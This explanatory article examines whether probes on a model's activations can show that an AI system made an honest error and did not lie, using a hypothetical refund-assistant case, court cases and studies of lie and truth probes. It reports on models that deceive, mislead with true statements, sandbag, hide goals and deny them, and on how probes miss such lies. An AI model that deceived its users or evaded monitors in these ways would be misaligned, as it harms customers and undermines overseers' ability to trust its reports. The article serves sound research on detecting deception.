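# Internal evidence of honest error as a defense against claims that an AI system deceived

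## What the honest-error defense claims and what a probe measures

A language model can produce a false statement because it has the facts wrong, or because it has the facts right and states something else. The words may be identical in both cases. Since the early 2020s, researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Probes are meant to detect whether the model represents a statement as true, or whether it is lying. Most of this research aims to catch deceptive systems, but a developer can also use a probe to defend a model accused of lying. In this honest-error defense, the developer presents the probe's output as evidence that the model was only mistaken. The strength of the defense depends on what the probe measures, how often it is wrong, and what exactly the accuser has alleged.

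### The refund case

In a hypothetical case, an online shop uses a customer-service assistant that runs on a developer's language model. In its instructions, the shop asks the assistant to settle complaints within a single conversation. The assistant can use a refund tool, software that sends money back to a customer's card. A customer who has returned a pair of headphones asks where her 84 dollars are, and the assistant replies that it has issued her refund and that the money will arrive within five days. No money arrives, and the shop's payment records contain no refund.

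The customer claims that the assistant deceived her to get rid of her complaint. The developer replies that the model made a mistake, and as proof it publishes one probe reading that it says shows the model believed the refund had gone through. The customer has only her copy of the chat, while the developer also has the log of tool calls, any reasoning text the model wrote before it answered, the model itself, and any other probe readings.

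Real companies have faced the same situation without the probe. In April 2025, a support bot at Cursor, which makes AI coding software, told a user about a new rule limiting each subscription to one device. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the bot had made the rule up, and a co-founder of the company apologized for "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot." This is the usual form of the honest-error claim, an assertion with no measurement to support it. If a probe worked, its reading would add evidence about the model's state when it answered.

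### Honest error, knowing falsehood and deception

An honest error is a false statement that the model took to be true at the time. A knowing falsehood is a statement that the model takes to be false when making it. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues use the second term this way in *Telling FIBS* (2026) and point out that a knowing falsehood can be objectively true. Suppose the assistant announced that a refund had gone out while taking that to be false, but someone in the shop's accounts department had already paid the customer by hand. The announcement would be correct but still a knowing falsehood.

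Both definitions depend on what a model believes, which is hard to define in general. Hollinsworth and colleagues use a working definition that accepts any of three kinds of evidence. The first is the context itself. If the refund tool returned an error message and the assistant then announced a refund, the log is enough to show that the model had the correct information, without a probe. The second is neutral elicitation, which means asking the model the same question without the pressure or incentive present in the disputed exchange. In the refund case, an investigator would delete the shop's request to settle complaints in one conversation, change nothing else, and see whether the model still reports a refund. If it now reliably answers that no refund has gone out, the original statement counts as a knowing falsehood. The third is training. The model is taken to believe whatever it must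 have learned in order to predict its training text so well. This criterion suits well-known facts and secrets that researchers have deliberately implanted, but it doesn't help with a refund that a customer requested this afternoon.

The defense depends on what the model believed in the context where it made the claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows that a prompt sometimes appears to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts its own answer from another conversation may be honest in both. The definition of honest error therefore includes the words "when it made it".

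Some statements fit neither category. PYMNTS uses "confabulation" for a system that lacks the answer and produces something that sounds right. Such a model has no belief about whether its statement is true. Companies that defend a chatbot as "mistaken" often seem to mean something like this, but the strict honest-error defense is the stronger claim that the model had a false belief.

Deception is different again because it concerns the effect on the listener. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome. They distinguish it from being incorrect, hallucinating, and saying something known to be false without intending to deceive. For example, a model that plays a liar in a story at the user's request knowingly makes false statements without deceiving anyone.

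The opposite case matters more for the defense, since a speaker can deceive without stating anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, recalls the testimony in *Bronston v. United States*. An examiner asked Mr. Bronston whether he had ever had accounts in Swiss banks, and he replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also had personal accounts, and his reply led the examiner to think he hadn't. If the payments team had already refused her request, the refund assistant could have deceived her in the same way by writing, truthfully, that it had passed the request to the team and that most refunds arrive within five days.

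Berger tested whether language models can mislead without lying and whether truth probes detect it. He gave three small open models 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and a misleading answer that was not false, and told them to deceive without lying. Given two worked examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B 67 times, while Mistral-7B did no better than chance. Truth probes that he had trained on bare statements flagged about 84 percent of the lies for both Llama and Gemma, but only 54 percent of the misleading answers for Llama and 47 percent for Gemma. Training the probes on short dialogues raised the figures for misleading answers to 74 percent for Llama and 64 percent for Gemma. The models were picking from a list under instruction, so the experiment shows that they can mislead this way but is little evidence of how often a deployed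 system would. It does show that a developer using a probe trained on bare statements could have obtained a reading of "true" for roughly half of the deliberately misleading answers. Even if accurate, such a reading is no defense against this kind of accusation, because the customer's complaint is that a true sentence misled her.

### How a probe turns activations into a verdict

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe takes some of these activations as input.

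*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of how to build a lie probe, which distinguishes lying or deceptive answers from honest ones. The researchers read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B after layer 22 of 80. They trained the probe on pairs of conversations. In one, the user told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other, a dishonest one. The researchers then inserted the same true fact as the model's reply in both, for instance that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth. They collected activations partway through the sentence, when it could still have ended truthfully or not. Because the replies were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the instruction.

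A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the weights that best separate the two sets. With those weights written as *w* and the activations at token *t* as *x*ₜ, the score of a token is the weighted sum *w*·*x*ₜ, and the score of a whole reply of *T* tokens is the average:

S = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*_T) / *T*

The probe gives each reply a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a reply counts as a lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran the probe on the model's replies to ordinary requests unrelated to deception, and set the threshold at the score that 1 percent of those replies exceeded. They classified any reply above it as deceptive.

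The training pairs consist of true sentences under two different instructions and contain no deception. The researchers hoped that the difference within each pair would reflect an intent to deceive, and the probe also worked on more realistic tests, such as one in which a simulated trader hid its use of inside information. But it scored honest replies in those tests higher than ordinary chat, often above the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that the probe responds partly to whether a situation is related to deception. A score therefore combines the property a court or customer cares about with others that tended to accompany it.

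A truth probe is trained on different material. Berger's procedure is typical. It uses about 6,000 short statements on topics such as animals, cities and companies, half of them true and half altered to be false. The model reads each statement, its activations are recorded at the last token, and a classifier is fitted to separate the true statements from the false ones. Because the labels record what is true in the world, the probe learns how the model represents truth only to the extent that the model knows these facts. Facts about animals and cities are also very different from whether a tool call two messages ago succeeded.

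More recent probes read more of the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, labeled by whether they contain a knowing falsehood, and trained several probes, including a small neural network that reads several layers and many tokens together. To score a reply, they often append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", run the probe once with the answer "Yes." and once with the answer "No.", and take the difference between the two scores. The result comes from text that the investigator added afterward, so a developer who offers such a result should also give the question's wording.

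Their best evidence that activations carry information that the text lacks comes from two model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it, so only that one was lying. With the reasoning text removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, and the probe still told them apart almost perfectly. This is close to what the honest-error defense needs, but the honest model's denial was true, and the defense has to distinguish a lie from a mistake. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran into this problem in a test they had to set aside, in which an AI agent faces an audit. They could not determine whether Llama's incorrect answers were deceptive or confused. The customer and the developer disagree about whether an answer was a lie or a mistake, and nobody can check a probe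 on that question without cases where somebody knows which it was.

### Measuring a probe's errors

Suppose a laboratory tests a lie probe on 1,100 replies and knows from other evidence which were lies. The counts below are invented.

| | Probe flags a lie | Probe reports no lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lied | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| The model was honest | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real lies that the probe flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent, and the miss rate is the remaining 20 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of honest statements that the probe flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5 percent. False positives matter to someone using a probe to accuse a model, but a developer using one to excuse a model depends on the miss rate, because each of the 20 missed lies would have produced a reading that the developer could publish as evidence of honesty.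 For a truth probe, the corresponding error is classifying a statement as true when the model represents it as false.

Overall accuracy can mislead when honest replies far outnumber lies. The probe in the table is right in 1,030 of 1,100 cases, about 94 percent, but a broken probe that never flagged anything would score 91 percent on the same test. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed. By this measure, the first probe scores (0.80 + 0.95) / 2, or 0.875, and the broken one scores 0.5, the same as chance.

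All of these figures depend on the threshold. AUROC, which most papers on probes report, does not. It is the probability that a probe scores a random lie above a random honest statement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest statements score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A threshold of 0.55 would catch two of the three lies, and a threshold of 0.95 would catch none, but the AUROC would be the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues saw this in practice when they read activations just two layers further on. Their probe still separated lies from honest replies reasonably well, but it caught almost none of the insider-trading lies at its fixed threshold. A developer who defends a verdict of "no lie" by quoting the probe's AUROC has therefore left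 out the miss rate at the threshold it used, which is the figure that matters.

### Belief readings and negative readings

The "probe reading" that the developer published in the refund case could mean two different things. If the developer used a truth probe, the result is a belief reading, a report that the model represented the statement about the refund as true. If it used a lie probe, the result is a negative reading, which means the score fell below the threshold for classifying a statement as a lie. Either is a favorable reading when a developer offers it in its defense, and a press statement might describe either as "our analysis found that the model was not lying".

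A belief reading has specific content that other evidence can contradict. If the tool log shows an error message just before the assistant announced the refund, a report that the model represented the refund as complete becomes hard to believe, and the developer has to explain how the model came to disregard the message. An accurate belief reading, taken on the right statement at the right moment, would also establish the defense against the claim that the model knowingly said something false, because a false statement that the model took to be true is an honest error by definition.

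A negative reading establishes less, even if the probe never errs. It would rule out a lie, but it would leave open whether the model believed the refund was complete or had no view and produced the sentence that usually follows such a question. Real probes also err. A lie probe that fails to generalize from its training material to customer-service chats will give a negative reading whether or not the model is lying.

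Researchers who want to monitor millions of conversations usually choose a threshold that keeps false alarms rare, which makes negative readings even easier to get. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs to flag 1 percent of ordinary replies, so a reply can score higher than 98 of every 100 ordinary replies and still pass. Such a score is a reason for suspicion, but the developer could truthfully call it a negative result. Anyone judging the defense should therefore ask for the score itself, along with the scores of comparable replies known to be honest.

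### Which accusations the defense would answer

If the reading is sound and the model did take the refund to be complete, that would help against claims that require knowledge or intent, such as fraud in the refund case. Defamation is a current example. In the United States, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over invented accusations of sexual assault and other crimes in the output of its AI products. Google moved to dismiss, arguing among other things that he had pleaded no facts to support actual malice. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams denied the whole motion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, under a Delaware standard that requires only that a claim be conceivable.

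Even here the defendant is the company, and a probe reads only the model. In its commentary on the complaint, the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) gave particular weight to the allegation that Google's executives and lawyers had actual knowledge of the false statements. Evidence from the model's activations would not address that allegation, or a charge that the company was reckless in leaving the system unchanged after repeated complaints. Starbuck also relied on the AI's own statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that his own complaint described the system as unreliable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports that the judge let the allegation stand at this early stage because the AI's statement could have been true.

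The defense achieves little against claims that do not depend on knowledge, and it may do harm. Negligence in California requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and an injury caused by the breach, and an analysis by the California Legislature applies this to developers whose oversight or deployment of an AI system falls below a reasonable standard. A developer that let an assistant announce refunds without checking the payment system could be negligent even if the model was honestly mistaken, and the reading of the model's belief would confirm that the product gave out wrong information about its own actions. OpenAI defeated a claim of this kind in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case about a false accusation of embezzlement, but it used a different sort of evidence. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, its expert testified about the company's efforts to reduce mistaken output. A product-defect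 claim depends on the product's design, and a claim over a misleading trade practice commonly depends on whether the practice was likely to mislead customers, regardless of the business's intent. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a group of pending California cases that accuse OpenAI of both product liability and violating the state's consumer fraud law.

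California also bars a related defense. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis *AB 316* (2025) reports no known case of a defendant succeeding with that plea. It gives the example of Air Canada, which argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The argument failed, and the airline had to pay a passenger for the chatbot's wrong advice about fares.

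Claiming that the model was mistaken is different from raising the defense that the section bars. The section also allows other defenses and evidence about causation and foreseeability, so on its face it does not exclude a probe reading. The law firm Baker Botts likewise reads the prohibition as narrow. But a developer that used the reading to argue that the error was the model's, and *therefore* not its own, would be raising the barred defense in other words. No ruling that applies the section to such evidence has come to light, and public reports up to September 2026 show no court case or regulatory proceeding in which a developer offered a probe reading as evidence that its model had made an honest error.

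## Explanations of a false statement that a favorable reading leaves open

If the developer in the refund case publishes a favorable reading, several explanations of the false statement remain possible. The assistant may have sincerely believed that the refund had gone through. It may also have guessed, repeated a belief that its prompt or persona gave it, produced the sentence as a trained reflex without any belief about the refund, or told a lie that the probe missed. "Honest error" fits some of these explanations much better than others, and it is rarely possible to distinguish them from a single reading.

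### A sincere false belief

The refund tool might have returned the message "request accepted", which the assistant took to mean that the money was on its way. The payment system then rejected the request. A good truth probe would show that the model represented its statement as true, and a good lie probe would score the reply as honest. "Honest error" describes this case exactly, and the log supports that description because it contains the message that led to the false belief.

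The case is harder when the model had the right information and didn't use it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, gave three small open models tasks that tend to produce wrong answers, such as naming a politician born in New York City. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Hillary Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to such questions contradicted it, which showed that the model had the fact that ruled the answer out. They then gave the model its wrong answer as the start of a reply, let it continue writing, and recorded whether it retracted the answer, that is, acknowledged the mistake unprompted. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26 percent of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions and 15 percent on a set that asked for the child of a named parent. The other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B, retracted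 between 1.5 and 13 percent.

The models could have taken their wrong answers to be true, or they could have recognized the errors and carried on. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained truth probes on 2,400 general quiz questions, half of them paired with wrong answers, and applied the probes to the activations just after each disputed answer. The scores predicted poorly whether the answer was correct, but much better whether the model would retract it. Yang and Jia write in their introduction that the probes "cannot distinguish" right answers from wrong ones during generation, but their detailed results support the weaker claim that the scores track correctness less well than retraction. They conclude that a model usually lets a wrong answer stand because it takes the answer to be true at that moment, even though it gives the correct fact in a separate conversation.

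They also tested whether this internal state affects what the model does. They averaged the activations after correct quiz answers, subtracted the average after incorrect ones, and called the difference *v*. At the last token of a disputed answer, they then changed the activations *x* to

*x*′ = *x* ± α*v*

where α sets the strength of the change. Subtracting *v* made the models retract more than 70 percent of all answers, including many correct ones, and adding it reduced retractions to almost none. Since *v* came from unrelated quiz questions, this is good evidence that the probes pick up something the models use. It isn't simply uncertainty, because three measures of how unsure Llama was predicted retraction barely better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.505 and 0.533. The pattern also held in Llama-3.1-70B, though the probes predicted its retractions less well. Yang and Jia left out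 reasoning models, which write long chains of thought and often correct themselves, so the result may not carry over to them.

An accuser will point to the belief the model expressed when asked about the fact directly, and a developer will point to the belief in its activations when it answered. For an accusation of lying, the belief at the time of the answer should count. A person who says a meeting is on Tuesday, but would have said Wednesday if asked to read out her calendar, has made a slip. Hollinsworth and colleagues' working definition gives the same result, because under it neutral elicitation counts only where some pressure or incentive could be expected to produce the false answer. The birthplace questions gave the models no incentive to name the wrong politician. "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" is also a different question, rather than the same question without the pressure.

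This rule favors developers, because often the only evidence of a momentary belief is the probe itself. A developer could answer any proof that the model had the facts by claiming that it momentarily failed to use them. That claim is weaker when an incentive was present, such as the shop's instruction to settle complaints in one conversation, because the incentive could also explain the false statement. The claim also doesn't help against an accusation of negligence, because a model that has a fact and fails to use it has a defect that a developer can sometimes reduce. Yang and Jia raised Llama's retraction rate on the birthplace questions from 26 to 85 percent with additional training, though the model also retracted more correct answers.

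### A guess with no settled belief

The assistant may never have checked on the refund, and may have announced it only because such conversations usually end that way. A truth probe should then give a score near the middle of its range. A developer who reports only which side of the threshold the score fell on can end up describing a guess as "the model represented the statement as true". A lie probe would probably give a negative reading, since the model would not be contradicting anything it believed.

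"Honest error" is misleading here because the model had no false belief. More accurately, it stated as fact something it had no basis for. The customer could reasonably consider that almost as bad as a lie, since she relied on the assistant to have checked.

An early study tried to separate guesses from lies by measuring confidence. By 2023, several researchers had found that truth probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some described the mismatch as lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the probability that a model assigned to an answer with the probability that a probe assigned to it, and divided the disagreements into three classes:

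- *Confabulation*: the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe is unsure.
- *Deception*: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- *Heterogeneity*: the model and the probe are each more accurate on different groups of questions.

Confident contradictions were rare on yes-or-no questions taken from web searches and on science exam questions. They were common only in CREAK, a collection of factual claims on which the probe itself made many errors. Liu and colleagues kept "deception" in quotation marks and noted that the pattern was necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. They studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are far smaller and older than current assistants, so the proportions they found are now only of historical interest.

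Their attention to the probe's confidence is still useful, because a threshold of 0.5 counts scores of 0.55 and 0.98 both as "true", even though a score of 0.55 is what a guess would look like. This reading requires a calibrated probe, one for which about 70 percent of the statements scored at 0.7 are true. Liu and colleagues found that their probes were well calibrated on new questions from the datasets they had trained them on. A developer would have to show that its probe is also well calibrated on statements about refunds.

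### A belief that came from the prompt or persona

A model's instructions can include false information, and the model may believe it. If the shop's instructions wrongly stated that the warehouse refunds every return on arrival, the assistant could sincerely tell the customer that the warehouse had refunded her.

Smith and colleagues argue that prompts can change beliefs, relying mainly on a case about identity. They gave Google's Gemini a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that described Gemini as Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then introduced itself as Qwen. Someone building a test for lie detectors might record this as a lie, because Gemini gives its real name without such a prompt.

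To check, Smith and colleagues told Gemini it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. It still identified as Qwen. They had to interrogate it at length with convincing evidence, or use contrived prompts that resembled jailbreaks, before it identified as Gemini again. The same invitation to stop role-playing almost always worked when the system prompt came from MASK, a lying benchmark whose scenarios include a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. It also worked when the prompt told Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen. Most of the models they asked rated the plain Qwen prompts as far more plausible than the MASK scenarios. Smith and colleagues infer that a plausible prompt can change the model's belief about itself, while an implausible one only leads it to role-play.

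Gemini might instead have been following its system prompt faithfully without believing it. Smith and colleagues reject this explanation because the "pretend" version did not have the same lasting effect. That isn't conclusive, because an instruction to pretend, unlike a flat statement of identity, implies that the pretense can end, so a model that merely followed instructions could have behaved the same way. The evidence also comes entirely from conversation, with no probe readings. This fits their definition of belief, under which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behavior. Anyone who thinks a belief must correspond to some internal state would want evidence from inside the model as well.

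If the prompt did create the belief, an accurate truth probe would show that the model represented "I am Qwen" as true, and an accurate lie probe would not flag the statement. "Honest error" would then describe the model's state correctly but leave out that the prompt caused it. Role-play needs a different description. When Gemini played the secret service agent, it narrated its own posture and expression like a novelist, which suggests that it neither believed the scene nor tried to fool anyone. A favorable reading alone doesn't show which of these happened. Finding out whether a given probe detects the persona's beliefs or the model's ordinary ones requires tests on personas that were deliberately given false beliefs.

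### A trained reflex

A model can also learn to produce a sentence in certain situations without any belief about whether it is true. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has previously got it into the garden. The dog need not have any idea what its owner believes. They also describe a language model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. Training may even have led it to believe that the right answer depends on the user's name, which would be a strange but sincere belief.

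The refund assistant could have acquired such a reflex if the people who rated its replies during training preferred the ones that announced a refund. It would then announce a refund at the end of a complaint whatever the refund tool had returned. A lie probe might well give a negative reading, because Smith and colleagues expect reflexes of this kind to have special mechanisms, which need not resemble those behind deliberate lies. A truth probe could give either reading. If it showed that the model represented the announcement as false, the statement would be a knowing falsehood, even if it was automatic.

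Training a model to repeat a falsehood does not necessarily make it look sincere. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested six models developed in China on 90 politically sensitive questions that such models are known to answer falsely. In every model but the smallest, their probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, they used only answers that another model had judged clearly false or clearly truthful, which made the test easier and excluded more than 80 percent of each model's answers. Each model's truthful answers also came from at most 22 of the questions, so the probes may have partly been distinguishing between questions.

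An investigator can test for a reflex by changing what the listener knows. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the behavior is probably conditioned. In the refund case, the investigator could rerun the conversation and have the customer mention that she can see the shop's payment records. A lie meant to end the complaint would then be pointless, so a model lying for that purpose should change its answer, while a model responding by reflex should give the same answer as before.

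"Honest error" is a poor description of a false statement produced by reflex, because the model did not take the statement to be true. If the developer's own training rewarded the statement, calling it a "mistake" also obscures why the model produced it.

### A lie that the probe missed

The remaining explanation is that the assistant represented the refund as not issued but said it had been, and the probe missed the lie. The published reading could be identical to one from a sincere mistake, but the label "honest error" would be false. Two model organisms from Hollinsworth and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell a missed lie from a belief that belongs to a persona.

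#### The Bird Labs model

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B whose behavior depended on one line in its system prompt. If the line identified the user as an enterprise customer, the model recommended renting computer chips from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and denied having a goal of promoting the company when asked. For free-tier customers, it behaved like the original model. The researchers gave secret written instructions to a copy of the model, then trained the final version to imitate that copy without seeing the instructions, so that the goal was stored in the model's weights.

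After training, the model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 enterprise conversations about chips and in none of the 159 free-tier ones. It denied the goal in both tiers. The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag about 2 percent of honest answers. At that threshold, it flagged 94 percent of the enterprise denials but only 2 percent of the free-tier denials. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 for the enterprise tier and 0.745 for the free tier.

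Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier line activates a separate persona, which "believes" that it has no hidden goal. On this reading, the probe was right not to flag the denials. They may even have been true, since the model pursued no such goal with free-tier customers. But if "you" in the customer's question means the whole product, the denials were false, because the same model was steering its enterprise customers.

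Alternatively, the model may have had the information in both tiers, and the probe missed the lie in one of them. Two details give this reading some support. An AUROC of 0.745 means that the free-tier denials still tended to score higher than honest answers about other goals, although the probe may have been responding to the topic. The researchers had also trained the model to reveal its goal when given a password. In the free tier, it recited the Bird Labs instructions in only one of 100 attempts, but this shows that the free-tier persona could occasionally access the information.

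The behavior still favors the persona reading, since a model hiding an active goal should have recommended Bird Labs at least sometimes. An investigator could test this reading further by asking the free-tier persona what it would recommend to an enterprise customer who needed chips. If the persona regularly predicted Bird Labs, it would have access to the fact it was denying. The investigator could also have the same persona lie about something it clearly knows. If the probe caught those lies but passed the denials, the denials would be less likely to be lies it had missed. If it passed both, it would have little value in that tier.

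#### The math sandbagger

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. The math sandbagger is a model organism trained to do badly on math questions in English and to deny doing so. The probe separated its false denials from its honest answers with an AUROC of only 0.63. At the threshold for 2 percent false positives, the probe flagged 13 of 282 lies. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when a math question and the model's deliberately poor answer appeared earlier in the conversation.

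Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that, despite its training, the model did not necessarily believe it had the hidden goal until the example reminded it. They offer two more pieces of evidence. First, this model tends to write in its reasoning that it is "trained to" underperform, whereas the other organisms state what they do or know, and this difference may have made the probe less accurate. The second comes from an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. The oracle flagged only 6 percent of the sandbagger's lies at the same false-positive rate, compared with 13 to 99 percent for the other seven organisms.

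The case for a missed lie is at least as strong. The researchers counted a denial as a lie only if a monitor found the hidden goal in the chain of thought that preceded it, so the model had written about its goal just before denying it. Under their definition, reasoning is part of the context, and clear evidence in the context is enough to establish belief. The probe, however, read a replay of the conversation with the reasoning removed and a question about truthfulness added. Even if the belief was missing in the replay, the model may have held it when it wrote its denial.

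In a separate comparison, the researchers left the reasoning in and added no question. The AUROC was still only 0.70, while the other two groups of organisms averaged 0.91 and 0.95. This suggests the probe was part of the problem. The oracle's AUROC of 0.80 also supports this, because it means the activations contained information about the lies that the probe had not used.

The rise to 0.93 fits either reading. The example may have made the model aware of its goal, or it may have made the lie easier for the probe to detect, because the researchers had trained the probe on statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation and the poor math answer created such a contradiction. To separate the two readings, an investigator could add evidence of the goal that the model already has, such as its own earlier reasoning, and see how much the scores change. A large change would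 suggest that the probe depends on written evidence. The investigator could also check whether the model answers math questions badly right after a denial, though bad answers alone would not rule out a reflex.

With that threshold, a developer could have published negative readings for 269 of the 282 denials, even though in each case the model had written about the goal just before denying it.

### Pleading the sincerity of a persona the developer created

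The free-tier Bird Labs persona has no hidden goal because its makers trained it that way. If a company sold such a model and a free-tier user accused it of deception, the company could offer an accurate reading showing that the persona was sincere. That would rebut the claim that the persona lied, but the company would still have built a product that conceals what it does to other customers. Similarly, a sales manager who gives a new employee a false product sheet cannot defend the company by proving that the employee believed it.

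Developers can reasonably object that a rule excluding beliefs they caused would exclude every honest-error defense, because everything a model believes comes from its training or its prompt. The rule should depend on what the people responsible knew and intended. If a model absorbed an outdated fact from its training text, the developer can fairly claim that the error was honest. If the developer deliberately gave the model a belief the developer knew was false, the reading shows only that the developer succeeded, and the accusation of deception then applies to the developer. A false statement in the shop's instructions would be primarily the shop's responsibility, and the developer could use the reading to show that its model had repeated what it was told.

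Researchers already use training to implant beliefs in models deliberately. Smith and colleagues describe synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that treat a false claim as fact. It sometimes produces the intended belief and sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. A developer could therefore train a model to believe a false statement before the model makes it, and a reading would then correctly show that the model believed it. So a developer that claims its model was sincere should also disclose the system prompt and any training aimed at the subject of the statement.

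The hardest cases involve false beliefs that nobody chose but the developer's incentives favored. Suppose the developer trained the assistant to close as many complaints as possible, and the training gradually made it too ready to conclude that a refund had gone through. Each announcement could then be sincere. Smith and colleagues give the example of a stick insect, whose camouflage deceives predators without the insect intending it, because evolution kept the shapes that worked. Training can select convenient beliefs similarly. The customer would do better to examine many conversations than to dispute one reading. If the assistant often announces refunds that never happened but almost never overlooks ones that did, the errors consistently help to close complaints, and the developer has to explain why its training produced them.

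## How often probes miss lies

Published tests of probes have found miss rates from almost zero to almost 100 percent. The rates were low mostly when models were prompted to lie, and high when models had learned to lie in training or when the probe's training data did not include the kind of lie being tested.

### A well-known figure and its correction

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their lie probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat. If that rate held for customer-service chats, the probe would miss at most one lie in twenty.

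In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, tried to reproduce the result. They could match the reported performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the published method and the released code. The published method sets the threshold on the average score of each reply, but the code pooled the token scores from all the replies and took the 99th percentile. When they corrected this, the miss rate on a set of role-playing scenarios rose from 4 to 26.8 percent.

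Detection fell, so the correction must have raised the threshold, and the old threshold must have flagged more than 1 percent of ordinary replies. This is slightly surprising, because single tokens vary more than averages do. The likely reason is that long replies supply most of the tokens, so a few short replies with high scores barely affect the pool. The corrected figure covers only the role-playing set, and the correction did not change the probe's ability to rank lies above honest replies. But changing the threshold multiplied the misses by almost seven, so a developer that quotes a detection rate should also publish how it calculated the threshold.

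### Lies on instruction and lies learned in training

The replication was a side result of a larger study. Cooney and colleagues wanted to know whether detectors work better on more capable models, and whether a detector that catches lies a model was instructed to tell also catches lies it learned to tell in training.

To compare models, they built a test called Varied Deception from trivia questions. Each question came once with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a system prompt that encouraged lying, for example through pressure, a role or a direct order. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which they took as evidence that it knew the answer. They ran the test on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters,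 using four detectors:

- *A lie probe* built to the recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- *The Did-You-Lie probe*, a new design that asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its "yes" or "no".
- *An unrelated-questions classifier*, which reads no activations. It asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the reply and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.
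- *A chain-of-thought judge*, for which GPT-5.5 Pro reads the model's reasoning and answer, but not its system prompt, and grades from 0 to 10 how sure it is that the model lied. A grade of 8 or more counts as a lie.

The researchers set the thresholds of the first three detectors to flag 1 percent of replies to ordinary requests. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The lie probe's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 on Qwen3-4B to 0.95 on several larger models.

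Testing for learned lies required models that demonstrably believed the opposite of what they said. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held such contrary beliefs. If a model sincerely believes its trained falsehood or repeats it as a reflex, a detector that doesn't flag the statement as a lie has made no error. The researchers therefore trained 13 new organisms on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with seven kinds of hidden behavior. One is making up academic citations on AI safety. Another is assuming that the user is female while denying having any information about the user's gender.

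Each organism writes about its secret in its chain of thought and then denies it in its answer. The researchers discarded any lie whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also checked whether the beliefs carried over to tasks outside the training data. For example, the model that believed its user was a woman used feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60 percent of such cases on Qwen 3.5 and in 78 percent on Qwen 3.6. An earlier organism of the same type, which other researchers had used to test lie detectors, did so in 49 percent.

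The three detectors that do not read the chain of thought lost most of their accuracy on these organisms. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
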